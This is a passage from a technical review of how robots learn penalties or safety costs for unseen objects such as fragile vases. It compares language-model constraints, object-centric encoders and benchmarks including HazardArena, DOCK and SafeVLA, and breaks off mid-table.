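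A separate test used more than 50 constraints with known answers, some about objects and scenes that weren't in the robot experiments. When asked for all the constraints at once, GPT-4o found 78% of the correct ones, but only 29% of the constraints it proposed were correct. Asking about one pair of objects at a time raised these figures to 99% and 60%. At those rates, a home that needs 100 constraints would get 99 of them and 66 needless ones. The researchers had adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data, so the figures may be lower for a new home. They did not report accuracy on unseen objects separately.

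Needless constraints did not appear to slow the robot down in a small user study. People who steered the arm to transport bottles completed 132 transports per hour with the filter and 120 without it, and the filter cut violations from 5% of the time to zero. In a real kitchen, the filter also stopped learned policies from putting a metal cup in a microwave and a pressurised spray can on a stove.

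### A penalty written as code

A language model can also write the cost function itself. In *OCALM*, Kaufmann, Blüml and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a short description of an Atari game and the format of its object list, which records each object's class, position, size and colour. The model first wrote small functions for relations between objects, such as whether two had collided. It then wrote a Python reward function that used them, and finally rescaled the rewards to lie between −1 and 1.

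In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. The generated program rewards progress and subtracts 1 if the chicken collides with a car. It checks every object of the class "Car", so it covers any number of cars, as a lifted rule would. The penalty is the same for hitting two cars at once as for hitting one, as it would be if the program took the maximum of the per-car penalties.

The researchers trained agents on these rewards and then measured the true game score. In Freeway and Seaquest, the agents did about as well as agents trained on the true score. In Pong they improved but still did worse than agents trained on the true score. Without the step about relations, agents failed to learn Freeway and Seaquest but did just as well in Pong and Skiing. The Freeway program written without that step had a bug and couldn't identify the player's chicken. Leaving out the step may not explain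 the whole difference, though, because this version also left out the rescaling.

A designer can read such a program and may find a bug like this before training starts. However, the game supplied a perfect object list, and Kaufmann and colleagues didn't test unseen objects. If a lorry were added to the traffic as a separate object class, the program would not penalise hitting it, just as a penalty on vases does not cover a wine glass.

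### Fragility scores, contact labels and stored rules

*Agentic RAG-VLM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to build a scene graph in which each node includes an object's position, category, state (empty, filled or stacked) and fragility score from 0 to 1. A wooden cube scores 0, a ceramic cup 0.3, a glass vase 0.8 and a wine glass 0.9. If a fragile object stands within 10 centimetres of the robot's target, fixed rules reduce the grip force by 20%, raise the approach by 3 centimetres and steer the gripper away from the fragile object. Filled containers require a slow, vertical approach.

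On four tasks with difficult surroundings, such as picking up a phone near a wine glass, the robot succeeded in 64.2% of trials with the scene graph and 25.0% without it. A simpler system that chose its grip by the target's size and fragility, but ignored neighbouring objects, also scored 25.0%, so a fragility score for the target alone wasn't enough.

This system's success rate was 54.4% on unseen kinds of object and 84.4% on familiar objects. The red vase is a new instance of a familiar kind, and the researchers also tested objects of that sort but gave no figure for them. All these results measure successful grasps rather than broken objects, and come from a simulator that scores each grasp with a formula.

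Saxena, Kroemer and Bajcsy describe VLTSafe in *Vision-Language Guided Safe Dynamic Manipulation via Object-Centric Transformers*. It uses GPT-4o to label each object "no contact", "gentle contact", "any contact" or "do not move over". A learned policy takes these labels as inputs while the robot pulls a box out from under another. With six objects and randomly assigned labels, the robot finished safely in 78.5% of simulated runs, compared with 40.5% for an ordinary neural network of similar size. In a test with eight objects, a real arm brushed against a plush toy and avoided a bowl.

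The simulations tested more objects and new combinations of labels, but not whether GPT-4o labels an unseen object correctly. Random labels are useful for training because they make the policy rely on the label rather than the object's shape. Because the labels were random, the 78.5% doesn't include labelling errors. GPT-4o assigns the labels once, at the start of a run, so a cup that someone fills during the run keeps its old label.

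Another approach is to store written rules and select the relevant ones for each task. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a library of 93 safety rules. GPT-5.5 describes the scene in words, and a small network decides which rules apply. On 150 new combinations of task and scene, the network found only 37.5% of the applicable rules, and 40.2% of the rules it chose were applicable. Choosing the same number of rules by similarity of wording gave 24.3% and 26.1%. A rule about liquids may resemble a request to move a cup even when there is nothing nearby for the liquid to damage.

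Because the network misses so many rules, a vision-language model checks each plan before the robot moves. The best of three versions correctly judged 97.7% of 390 test samples from unseen scenes. When the model rejects a plan, it also corrects the list of rules, and the system can add new rules to the library. After three rejected plans, the robot asks a person for help.

The researchers also ran the whole system on 50 scenes in groups of ten, letting it learn after each group. People confirmed 30%, 40%, 20%, 20% and 50% of the plans in successive groups as safe and complete. With only ten scenes per group, this isn't clear evidence of improvement. The scenes were new, but the researchers didn't report results for unseen objects separately.

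### Preferences summarised in words

The systems above mostly rely on general knowledge about hazards. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) describes an early robot that learned one person's preferences in words. The robot puts away objects left on the floor. Its language model received a few examples from one user, such as yellow shirts in the drawer and dark purple shirts in the closet. The model summarised them as a rule, light clothes in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, and then applied the rule to new objects.

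The researchers tested this on 96 written scenarios with two examples for each storage place. The table gives the share of unseen objects that each method assigned to the right place.

| Method | Accuracy on unseen objects |
|---|---|
| Language model without the user's examples | 45.6% |
| Language model with examples but no summary | 78.5% |
| Same place as the most similar example, by CLIP's text vectors | 83.7% |
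| Language model with its own summary | 91.2% |
| Language model with a summary written by a person | 97.5% |

Writing the rule down helped because it made the model choose a property that the examples shared. The most common failure was a summary that only listed the examples, which doesn't cover new objects, just as a penalty tied to three particular vases doesn't cover other vases. Accuracy was lowest, at 85.6%, when the user sorted by an attribute such as plastic or metal. The test only named objects in text, so these figures don't include errors in recognising real objects.

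A penalty could work the same way, although Wu and colleagues didn't test one. An owner might say that the robot must not knock over the blue glass vase or the wine glass, but the plastic vase and the cushions don't matter. The model could summarise this as "be careful with glass objects", and the owner could add "and porcelain" before anything broke. If the only examples were three blue glass vases, the penalties alone couldn't show whether the material or the colour mattered, but the model's general knowledge would probably still favour the material.

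Later work still uses readable rules but gets them from different sources. The library of safety rules grows from corrections to the robot's plans. Saxena and colleagues also mention *APRICOT* (2024), which infers preferences from demonstrations and from questions to the user. When the examples fit several rules, the robot could ask whether the plastic vase matters instead of guessing.

### Constraints stated on the spot

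An owner may think of a constraint only when the robot is about to violate it. Santos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, let people state constraints while a wheeled robot is moving. In one example, an ordinary mapping system treats an expensive hallway rug as free floor because it is flat, and the robot can't tell from the rug's shape that the owner wants to keep it clean.

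When the owner says "Don't drive over the expensive rug", a vision-language detector draws a box around the rug in the camera image. The system projects the box onto the floor using depth measurements and adds that region to the forbidden area. It then updates a safety filter based on a value function, similar to the one for the bag of Skittles. The update starts from the previous value function, which saves time because most of the room hasn't changed.

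In simulation, only the robot with both the spoken constraint and the safety filter avoided the walls and furniture as well as the rug or exercise area. Without the filter, a robot that gave the constraint to its planner either collided with something or drove over the rug. A real robot's travel time increased from 17.6 to 26.2 seconds when it avoided an area behind caution tape.

The wording of the request affected the size of the forbidden area. For an exercise area in a living room, "floormat and weights" produced a forbidden area 0.83 times the true size, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times the true size, which covered most of the room. For the rug, all four wordings gave roughly the right size. The word "expensive" made little difference there, but in a home with two rugs the detector would have to identify the expensive one.

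The timing of a command also matters. In one test, the filter took 3 seconds to update. When the command came 12 seconds into the run, the robot couldn't avoid the exercise area completely, though the filter still directed it out as quickly as possible.

A spoken constraint suits a single object such as an heirloom. But Santos and colleagues store it as an area of the floor, and their method only adds to the forbidden area. If the constraint protects a rug and someone moves the rug, its old place stays forbidden. Attaching the constraint to an entry in the object list would solve this, as long as the robot could keep track of the rug.

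### Why the robot's own model may not be enough

Many recent robots run on vision-language-action models, which are vision-language models trained further to output movements. Such a model might avoid hazards without a separate cost function, since it has learned from much of the same text and images as a vision-language model. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of tasks, one safe and one unsafe, that need nearly the same movements. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank on either a tray or a stove.

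Four models trained only on the safe tasks also completed more of the unsafe ones as they got better at the safe ones. The strongest, π0, completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the unsafe ones in simulation. It came close to completing the harmful action in 61% of the unsafe runs, so some of its apparent safety was due to a lack of skill. On a real arm, it completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones, which included throwing away valuables.

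Adding refusal examples to the training reduced the unsafe figure on the real arm to 0.4%, while the safe figure was 47.4%. In simulation, most of the remaining failures were on pairs where the safe and unsafe versions looked alike, such as handing different objects to a baby. The model may have learned to recognise particular unsafe requests rather than to judge harm. A glass vase and a plastic one would be similarly difficult.

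Separate vision-language models did recognise many of the hazards. This supports keeping the cost function separate from the policy, so that the robot has to use the models' knowledge before it moves. How well this works depends on how good that knowledge is.

### What a name leaves out

One objection is that a name doesn't specify an object's material or state. On the difficult examples that Gao and colleagues chose, the name of an object's kind didn't help in judging fragility. In their experiments, Brunke and colleagues told GPT-4o that the arm held a "cup of water", so the model didn't have to work out whether the cup was full.

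Longer descriptions can help, but only if the added words come from the image and not from what the model learned about that kind of object in general. The scene graph in *Agentic RAG-VLM* records whether a container is filled, and a vision-language model can describe a "plastic vase with a moulding seam" if it detects the seam.

*HazardArena* provides some evidence on how much such models use the image. The researchers asked the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B to judge whether tasks were unsafe, with different inputs:

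| Input | Unsafe tasks caught | Safe tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and image | 83.3% | 13.8% |
| Instruction only | 91.6% | 25.0% |
| Image only | 24.2% | 12.6% |

The instruction names the object and where it should go, and the model caught most hazards from that alone. Adding the image prevented some false alarms but also made the model miss more hazards. An image doesn't show what the robot is about to do, so the image-only result isn't a pure test of vision. Still, a model that depends this much on the instruction could easily treat a plastic vase as glass when the owner calls it "the vase".

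### Common opinion and one owner's wishes

Another objection is that a language model supplies common opinion, while the penalty should reflect what the particular owner minds. In the TidyBot test, common sense alone gave the user's preferred place for only 45.6% of unseen objects. Most people might call an old chipped mug worthless, but it could be the object its owner values most.

Common opinion is more useful for hazards that nearly everyone wants to avoid. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, which covers many of these, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove or serving peanuts to someone with an allergy. The researchers started from hospital injury reports and from photographs of homes and offices. A vision-language model suggested a dangerous addition to each photograph, such as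 a chainsaw on a table, and an image generator added it. The models being tested then had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable in a given situation.

The best result, 84.3% agreement with people's judgements, came from giving the model a "constitution", a list of rules that another model had generated from similar situations. These rules worked better than rules written by people or no rules. Automatic revision raised the score of one generated list from 68.7% to 80.6% and tended to make the rules more general.

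This agreement is with the majority view, because the researchers settled the correct answers by vote. They acknowledge that people differ in what they find desirable, and recommend adapting the rules to local circumstances instead of using one universal list. Suppose an owner shares the majority's view in 90% of cases, and the model's errors are unrelated to her disagreements. The model would then agree with her in 0.843 × 0.9 + 0.157 × 0.1, or about 77%, of cases. The drop from 84.3% would be concentrated in the cases where her wishes are unusual.

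*HazardArena* breaks the results down by type of hazard. With both the instruction and the image, Qwen3-VL-32B scored as follows:

| Hazard | Unsafe tasks caught | Safe tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Injury to people | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

The property category covers damaged or lost belongings, so it is the closest to the broken vase. A metal object in a power socket is dangerous in any home, but throwing away a ring is harmful only if someone wants to keep it. This difference may explain the zero in the property category, but that result may depend on very few cases, because the main set of tasks has only ten pairs across seven categories. A stronger model might also do better.

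A reasonable response is to divide the work between a language model and the owner. In the formula that combined an object's kind with other evidence, the model could estimate how likely a vase is to be glass and how much damage a fall would do. The owner's value $v_i$ should come from her own examples and instructions. Until she provides them, the model's estimate can serve as a default, but for property the default should be caution, because the robot has no reason to ask about a loss the model fails to flag.

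### When the name is wrong

Errors in naming objects also cause errors in the cost. In TidyBot's tests on a real robot, the overhead camera located 92.5% of the objects, the image classifier assigned 95.5% of those to the right category, and the robot carried out 96.2% of its chosen actions. The product of these figures is 85.0%, which matches the share of objects that the robot put away correctly. Given the category, the language model chose the right place and action every time, so all the losses came from perception and movement.

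The classifier did well partly because it had few names to choose from. It was right for 95.5% of the images when it chose among the two to five categories in the user's rule, 70.7% when it chose among the names of all the objects in the scenario, and 52.3% when it chose among the names from all the scenarios. Wu and colleagues therefore take the category names from the summary, so a robot with a rule about clothes only has to recognise clothes, not every type of shirt.

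Coarse names lack the detail that penalties need. "Container" is easier to recognise than "glass vase", but it leaves out the material, which is the property that matters. A rule about glass objects would give the classifier only two categories, glass and not glass, but CLIP's vectors separate materials poorly. TidyBot's classifier also tended to match part of a phrase, so "white socks" could match anything white. Similarly, "blue glass vase" might match a blue cushion.

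Asking the language model the same question repeatedly doesn't correct a wrong name. Suppose the list of categories has no entry for a snow globe, and the closest match is "ball". The system could ask ten times whether a ball breaks when it falls, get "no" as the majority answer, and then knock the snow globe off the shelf because it treats it as unbreakable. A threshold on the match, like the one for objects that fit no known kind, would let the robot leave the snow globe unnamed.

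## What tests on unseen objects have measured

A designer can test whether a robot would knock a snow globe off a shelf because it resembles a ball by training a penalty on some objects and measuring it on others. For a decisive test, she might train on twenty glass vases, then score the penalty separately on new vases and on new kinds of object, such as wine glasses, because a combined score can hide a failure. If the penalty is right for 95% of 90 new vases but only 20% of 10 wine glasses, the combined score is 87.5%, even though the robot would break most of the wine glasses.

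A test on unseen objects should include sturdy objects that look like the fragile ones, because a penalty for touching anything would be correct for every fragile object. It also needs a comparison with a cost function learned from whole images on the same data, to show whether dividing the scene into objects helped. The room should stay the same so that only the objects change. The test must measure harm separately from the learned cost function, for example by counting broken objects.

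None of the studies below meets all of these conditions. *OopsieVerse* measured damage but didn't test a learned penalty on held-out objects. Nakamura and colleagues measured harm with new objects by trying their filter on other bags of sweets, but they had no object-based cost to compare it with. Most other studies held out objects, or at least their colours, but measured something other than harm.

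### DOCK: distance to a goal

DOCK, by Liu and Ding, is the most careful comparison of object-based and whole-image costs. Its cost measures how far an object is from where the robot should put it. This is unrelated to harm, but the study tests new instances and new kinds of objects separately.

The researchers first examined a common whole-image cost. A robot considers many possible actions, predicts an image of each outcome, and chooses the one most similar to a picture of the goal. An encoder turns each small patch of an image into a vector, and the cost is the average squared difference between the two sets of vectors:

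$$c = \frac{1}{ND}\sum_{u=1}^{N} \lVert e_u - e_u^{\text{goal}} \rVert^2$$

Here *N* is the number of patches and *D* is the length of each vector. Liu and Ding ran 300 action sequences from each of 360 situations in a simulator, so that errors in predicting the outcome couldn't affect the result. Background patches made up 64.12% of the cost, patches showing the robot 33.09%, and patches showing the object 2.80%, so halving the object's part would lower the total by only 1.4%. The object accounted for only 0.31% of the difference in cost between actions. The cost's ranking of the actions had a correlation of 0.026 with their true progress on the task.

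These shares refer to positions in the image. The encoder mixes information between patches, so the background vectors may contain some information about the object. Even so, the cost was almost useless for choosing an action. *AnySafe* reports a related problem, that two scenes with similar DINOv2 vectors were not necessarily similarly safe. Its filter gave poor estimates without an extra learned layer to convert the vectors.

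DOCK replaces the whole image with one object vector:

$$z = \frac{\sum_u w_u e_u}{\sum_u w_u}$$

where $w_u$ is the fraction of patch *u* that the object's mask covers. A small network *f* then turns *z* into three coordinates. To train it, the researchers used the fact that an object in a robot's grip moves with the gripper, whose position the robot can calculate from its joint angles. If the gripper carries a cup 20 centimetres to the right, the coordinates before and after should differ by 2, because one unit stands for 10 centimetres. The cost is the distance between the object's coordinates now and in the goal image. Nobody has to label where the object is.

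The training data consisted of 404,397 pairs of images from 9,951 movements in 21 simulated kitchens. Training also adjusted the later layers of the encoder and included a second task, predicting the object's next vector from the robot's actions.

The learned cost solved 15 of the original 21 placement tasks, as many as a cost that used the object's true position. The learned cost was then tested without further training in new kitchens, on ten tasks with new instances and nine with new kinds. The table gives the rank correlation between each cost and the true distance to the goal. DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2 are encoders pretrained without labels, and each range covers two ways of fitting the network *f*.

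| Cost | Held-out instances | Held-out kinds |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, whole image | 0.046 | 0.052 |
| DINOv3, object vector without DOCK's training | 0.291 | 0.482 |
| DINOv3, DOCK | 0.796 to 0.843 | 0.729 to 0.740 |
| V-JEPA 2, whole image | 0.192 | 0.052 |
| V-JEPA 2, object vector without DOCK's training | 0.050 | 0.164 |
| V-JEPA 2, DOCK | 0.697 to 0.783 | 0.635 to 0.656 |

Isolating the object helped one encoder a good deal but made the other worse on the held-out instances. Most of the improvement came from learning what to measure in the object's vector. This fits the distance bound for the per-object function *g*, which also depends on the encoder.

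The gains in planning were smaller. With held-out instances, the planner solved five or six of the ten tasks using the best version of DOCK, depending on the run, and four using the best untrained cost. Using another version of DOCK, it solved only two or three. With held-out kinds, it solved six of nine tasks using the best version and three using the best untrained cost. Part of the gap between ranking and planning may come from the planner, since it solved only 15 of the original 21 tasks even when using the true distance.

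All these figures come from simulated images that leave out the robot's arm, which would usually be visible to a real camera. With the arm visible, DOCK's correlations on the two held-out sets fell to between 0.320 and 0.488, and it solved one to three tasks in each set, compared with none to two for the untrained costs. DOCK was trained only on images without the arm, to keep it from using the arm to locate the object.

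DOCK also relied on perfect masks from the simulator. Liu and Ding suggest that a video segmentation model could supply the masks on a real robot, but didn't test one. When the object was hidden in the goal image, the system had no mask and the robot stayed still.

The names of the held-out tests are imprecise. Only five of the ten "instance" tasks involve kinds found in the original kitchens, so the other five also test new kinds. Fish and eggplants appear in both sets. The kitchen layouts changed along with the objects, so the tests do not isolate the effect of new objects. The researchers also trained each model only once.

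The held-out results also omit a simple baseline, the distance between the centres of the object's masks in the two images. In the original kitchens, this baseline gave a correlation of 0.868, against 0.915 and 0.894 for DOCK. It involves no learning about objects and should work equally well on any kind, so without it we can't tell from the study how much of the transfer required learning.

A cost for distance is easier to transfer to unseen objects than a cost for harm. The distance cost should be the same for a glass vase and a plastic vase in the same place, but a breakage cost has to distinguish them, and nothing in DOCK's training encourages the encoder to retain the difference between the two. In DOCK's tests, a task also counts as solved if the object ends within 15 centimetres of its goal, with no check on whether it broke on the way.

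### Avoiding new objects by name

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tested a filter that is closer to a penalty. The filter receives an instruction such as "avoid the wine bottle" and blocks movements that it predicts will end in a collision. Its input is a single vector that averages the features of the whole scene and the instruction, so the system has no list of objects.

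The training objects were a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book. For the tests, the researchers replaced them with a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box, and kept the layout of the scene. Each test scene had two objects, and the instruction named the one the robot must not touch. The robot's controller headed for that object in one run and for the other object in another. A good filter should prevent contact in the first run and permit it in the second.

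| Task and objects | Touched the named object | Touched the permitted object | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbing, training objects | 26% | 74% | 48 points |
| Grabbing, new objects | 52% | 60% | 8 points |
| Wiping, training objects | 38% | 56% | 18 points |
| Wiping, new objects | 56% | 70% | 14 points |

The paper describes this as partial transfer, which seems to overstate the result for grabbing, since the filter hardly distinguished the forbidden object from the permitted one once both were new. For wiping, the filter kept most of the distinction, but it had been small to begin with.

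The yellow book is a new instance of a familiar kind, while the moka pot is a new kind. The paper combines the figures for the two, though separate figures would have been very informative. It also doesn't compare its filter with an object-based one, and it counts contact, which harms a wine bottle only if it is hard enough. The encoder's pretraining data probably included all these objects, so they were new only to the filter.

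In a block-stacking task from the same study, the filter apparently used both colour and shape. The robot had to pick up blocks in a set order, and the instruction named the next one by colour and shape. With three blocks, two of them in new colours, the robot kept to the order in 82% of runs. This fell to 72% when the researchers also replaced the two cubes with cylinders, and to 62% when they made a cube and a cylinder the same colour, so that only shape could identify the target. An owner would want a penalty for breakage to depend on colour and shape only as clues to the material.

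### SafeVLA: programmed costs and a learned policy

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model to find and pick up objects in simulated homes while keeping its costs within a budget. They started from SPOC, a model trained by imitation. They set the budget at 20% of the cost that the same model reached when trained on task reward alone with another method, FLaRe.

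They define each cost with a predicate. For harm that a single action causes, it has the form

$$\phi(s,a) = 1 \iff P_s(s) \wedge P_a(a) \wedge R(s,a)$$

$P_s$ is a condition on the situation *s*, such as a stove being within reach. $P_a$ is a condition on the action *a*, such as moving the arm, and *R* is the relation that makes the combination dangerous, such as contact with the stove. If all three are true, the cost is 1. Other predicates describe a sequence of events, and the system assigns a cost of 1 to the last step. A broken glass and a displaced cushion can therefore have the same cost, and the researchers list weighting costs by severity as future work.

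Of the five types of hazard, the one most similar to the vase example is called "fragile collection". The published procedure groups movable objects that stand close together, then reports a violation if the robot is in contact with an object in a group and that object's state has changed. It doesn't test whether the objects are fragile, so it would include plastic cups on a crowded shelf but not a glass vase standing alone.

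The rule for dangerous equipment uses a fixed list, which includes gas, a handsaw and a grenade. If the robot touches a listed object and changes its state, the cost is 1. Under this rule, the cost for a dangerous tool that isn't on the list is 0, even if it closely resembles a handsaw.

A third rule covers objects in precarious positions, such as a knife on the edge of a table. The simulator gives every object a tiny push of about 0.2 newtons, marks those that move too far as unstable, and puts everything back. Because this tests stability directly, it would cover an unstable object of any kind, but a robot in a real home can't undo the push.

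Summed over the three tasks, the trained model's cumulative cost was 10.31, which is 83.58% lower than FLaRe's 62.80. Its success rate was slightly higher.

| Hazard | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Getting stuck or colliding in corners | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Hitting objects that have gone out of view | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Fragile collections | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Objects in precarious positions | 0.220 | 0.055 |
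| Dangerous equipment | 0.020 | 0.065 |

Corners and blind spots account for about 97% of the reduction, so it mainly reflects the robot bumping into things less often. The cost for fragile collections fell by nine tenths, but it was small from the start. The cost for dangerous equipment was higher than FLaRe's but lower than the original imitation-trained model's 0.218.

For their out-of-distribution tests, Zhang and colleagues changed three aspects of the scenes' appearance:

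- the brightness, saturation and hue of the lighting
- the colours of floors, walls, doors, windows and ceilings
- the textures and hues of objects, including the target and the furniture

In the navigation task, the average cost was 1.854 in normal scenes, 2.490 with new lighting, 3.095 with new colours, 2.983 with new materials and 3.212 with all three changes. All five averages were well below FLaRe's 12.356 in normal scenes. In the task of picking up objects, changing the room's colours raised the cost most, from 0.372 to 1.816.

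Putting a new texture on a familiar object usefully tests whether the policy depends on appearance, but it doesn't test a new kind of object. Changing an object's material in the picture also doesn't change the cost of disturbing it. The test homes were new too, and the training scenes drew on a library of 800,000 3D models, but Zhang and colleagues don't report keeping any kind of object out of training.

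A further test used five new predicates that GPT-4 proposed after reviewing unsafe behaviour, such as mishandling electrical appliances or making an object fall. The total cost under these was 0.530 for SafeVLA and 11.140 for FLaRe. This is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because the original predicates already covered 95% to 100% of the violations of each new one.

In all these tests, the simulator calculates the cost from its own records of objects and contacts. The cost isn't learned, so it doesn't have to generalise to a new vase. The policy does generalise, in that the robot still moves carefully, but this depended on varied training. When the researchers trained with the same method in simple one-room scenes without the designed hazards, the navigation cost was 5.01 instead of 1.854. The robot also moved carefully when it couldn't complete its task. In scenes with novel goals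 and unfamiliar instructions, where almost every run failed, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.20 and FLaRe's was 71.68.

A robot with such a habit might well avoid a red glass vase, but it would probably avoid a plastic one too. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise limits SafeVLA's findings to the hazards in the evaluation, and adds that a budget on expected cost doesn't guarantee safety in any individual run.

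*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) estimates the cost from camera images instead of programming it. A vision-language model rates each image on several questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is. The system adds up the weighted ratings and calibrates them against one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened. Across five environments, its cumulative cost was 57% lower on average than SafeVLA's, and its success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

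A cost that comes from images can fail on a new object in ways that a programmed one can't. In a test from *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that supplies the ratings, missed all 250 violations when asked directly whether an image showed one. The best of the eleven models tested, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, found 56.4% of them. The same model may do better with several graded questions followed by calibration, as Qwen3-VL-8B is used here, and the images and tasks were different, so the two results for Qwen3-VL-8B don't contradict each other. But a designer should check the ratings on unseen objects before relying on them.

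### Relative positions in Visual Foresight

An older experiment, *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018), did hold out every test object from training. A real robot arm learned to predict video by pushing hundreds of other objects around without supervision. To carry out a task, the robot predicted the results of many possible movements and chose the one with the lowest cost.

The researchers had already noticed the problem that DOCK later measured. When the cost was the pixel difference from a goal image, the arm and its shadow dominated it, so the robot would often match the arm's position in the image and ignore the smaller objects.

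One of their alternatives was a classifier that judged whether an image showed the desired arrangement, such as a fork to the right of a plate. Training a new classifier for every task would have taken too many labelled images. They instead used meta-learning, which searches for starting weights θ that a few examples can adapt to a new task. The adapted weights are

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta \sum_{n} \mathcal{L}\big(1, f(o_n;\theta)\big)$$

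where the $o_n$ are images of the desired arrangement, *f* is the classifier's estimated probability of success, $\mathcal{L}$ is its error and α is the step size. In the training images, the arm was in random positions and about a third of the scenes included irrelevant objects. The classifier could therefore learn that neither mattered.

The test consisted of 20 tasks with 10 pairs of objects. All the objects, including the irrelevant ones, were new, and the user supplied five images of the desired arrangement. A task counted as a success if more than half of one object was in the right place relative to the other. The classifier led to substantially more successes than pixel difference or the distance between vectors from another learned encoder.

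The classifier's input was the whole image, without a list of objects, so a whole-image cost can transfer to new objects if its training varies everything that shouldn't matter. The comparison costs were also based on whole images, so the experiment doesn't show whether an object-based cost would have done better.

A penalty for holding a cup above a laptop could use the same method, since "above" is a relation much like "to the right of". An owner could safely stage five photographs with an empty cup, but a penalty for breakage would require five photographs of broken objects. The new tasks in the experiment also came with examples, so the experiment didn't test what the classifier would do with an object that nobody had demonstrated.

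Ebert and colleagues' video model also sometimes confused rigid objects with cloth, which matters for harm. They solved this by telling the model whether the object was hard or soft, although they expected more training data to make this unnecessary.

### Objects and pixels in reinforcement learning

Several studies compare object-based and whole-image inputs for agents that learn by trial and error. They measure task performance, but their results suggest when an object-based cost function might work better.

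Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, compared slots with a single vector for the whole image and with one vector per fixed region. They used simple two-dimensional scenes so that the slot networks could separate the objects well.

In one task, the agent had to reach a blue square, and touching any other object ended the attempt with no reward. Slots gave no clear advantage. Every method except the pretrained single vectors succeeded more than 80% of the time, including an ordinary network that learned from pixels.

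In a second task, the agent had to push the square to a goal. SLATE was the only slot network that managed this. It succeeded about 80% of the time, and the ordinary pixel network did equally well.

Slots had a large advantage when the agent had to compare objects. In two tasks that required finding the object that differed from the rest, SLATE succeeded about 98% of the time. The region-based methods failed, even though they used the same kind of network to combine their vectors. A relational penalty also compares objects, so it may benefit more from an object list than a penalty on single objects does.

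Yoon and colleagues changed only the colours of objects in one test, though they describe it as using unseen types of objects. In the first two tasks, they recoloured only the objects the agent had to avoid, and performance stayed about the same. An agent that avoids everything except a familiar target doesn't need to recognise the other objects. It would be safe around a red vase, but it would also avoid harmless objects such as cushions.

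In the comparison tasks, new colours could affect the answer, and every method that had done better than chance became much worse. Agents with perfect information about each object dropped the most, from almost 100% to 30% or less. Their input identified each object's type by a number, and they had never encountered the numbers for the new types. Slots were more robust in all but one case. A cost function that looks up an object's kind by number would have the same weakness, because the number carries no information about whether that kind resembles a vase.

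Slots also helped in a simulated task in which a robot finger had to touch one object before any other. SLATE's masks were imperfect and sometimes split objects, but the agent using them learned faster and reached a higher success rate than the pixel-based agent. Poor masks therefore don't always prevent an agent from learning a task, although split objects would distort a summed cost.

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, trained agents on Atari games and then altered the games. Some agents received ordinary images. Others received images that were blank except for the objects, which were shown in varying detail. Another group received a list of the objects' properties, such as position and size.

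When the researchers changed colours and other visual details, agents given masked images kept more of their performance than agents given ordinary images. Removing the background sometimes helped even in the original game. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents given masked images scored between 4,549 and 7,188 points without seeing the maze, while those given ordinary images scored 3,174.

An agent given a list of object properties can still learn to rely on the wrong object, as happened in Pong. All the agents learned to win 21 to 0. The researchers then made the opponent stop moving whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. The average result (the agent's points minus the opponent's) fell to −4.38 with ordinary images, stayed between 8.25 and 20 with masked images, and fell to −21, the worst possible result, with the list of properties. The agents using the list had learned to follow the opponent's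 paddle, whose position usually predicts the ball's. The list contained both the ball and the paddle, and nothing in training forced the agents to use the ball.

A penalty could go wrong in the same way if a laptop always stood next to a lamp during training. The function *g* partly protects against this because it scores one object at a time, so it can't use the lamp's position to score the laptop. But it can still apply the penalty to the lamp itself, as with the rug and the vase.

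Masks made agents perform worse when the relevant feature wasn't an object. In Riverraid, the player flies along a river, which the masks hid. Agents with masked images still scored about 8,000 points, apparently because they had learned the river's course by playing. When the researchers straightened the river, their scores fell to between 2,705 and 2,932 points, while agents with ordinary images still scored 6,689. A cost computed only from a list of objects would likewise miss a wet floor or a freshly painted wall if the list didn't include it. Changes to the rules of a game, such as how cars move in Freeway, also caused large drops that masks didn't prevent.

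More recent comparisons are also mixed. In *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025) compared one object-based method with several whole-image methods on simulated robot tasks, varying the background and the objects' colours, shapes and positions. The whole-image methods tended to fail in complex scenes, where the object-based method did better.

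*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) used questions about images to test new combinations of familiar properties, such as a red vase for a system that has encountered only blue vases and red cushions. Object-based encoders did better on the harder combinations and needed fewer images. Ordinary encoders did better only on the easier ones, and usually needed much more computation in the network that answered the questions. With enough varied data, ordinary encoders caught up or moved ahead. Object-based encoders may therefore help most when there is little feedback, as is usual when an owner teaches a robot at home.

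An object-based system can also fail when several objects interact, which is when a penalty is most needed. *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (2025) describes an agent whose learning was unstable, largely because its object vectors shifted during these interactions. Such shifts could cause a cost function to penalize damage that never happened or to miss real damage.

The table compares these studies with three from earlier in the field that bear on the same question.

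| Study | What the system learned | What the test held out | Result | Did it measure harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
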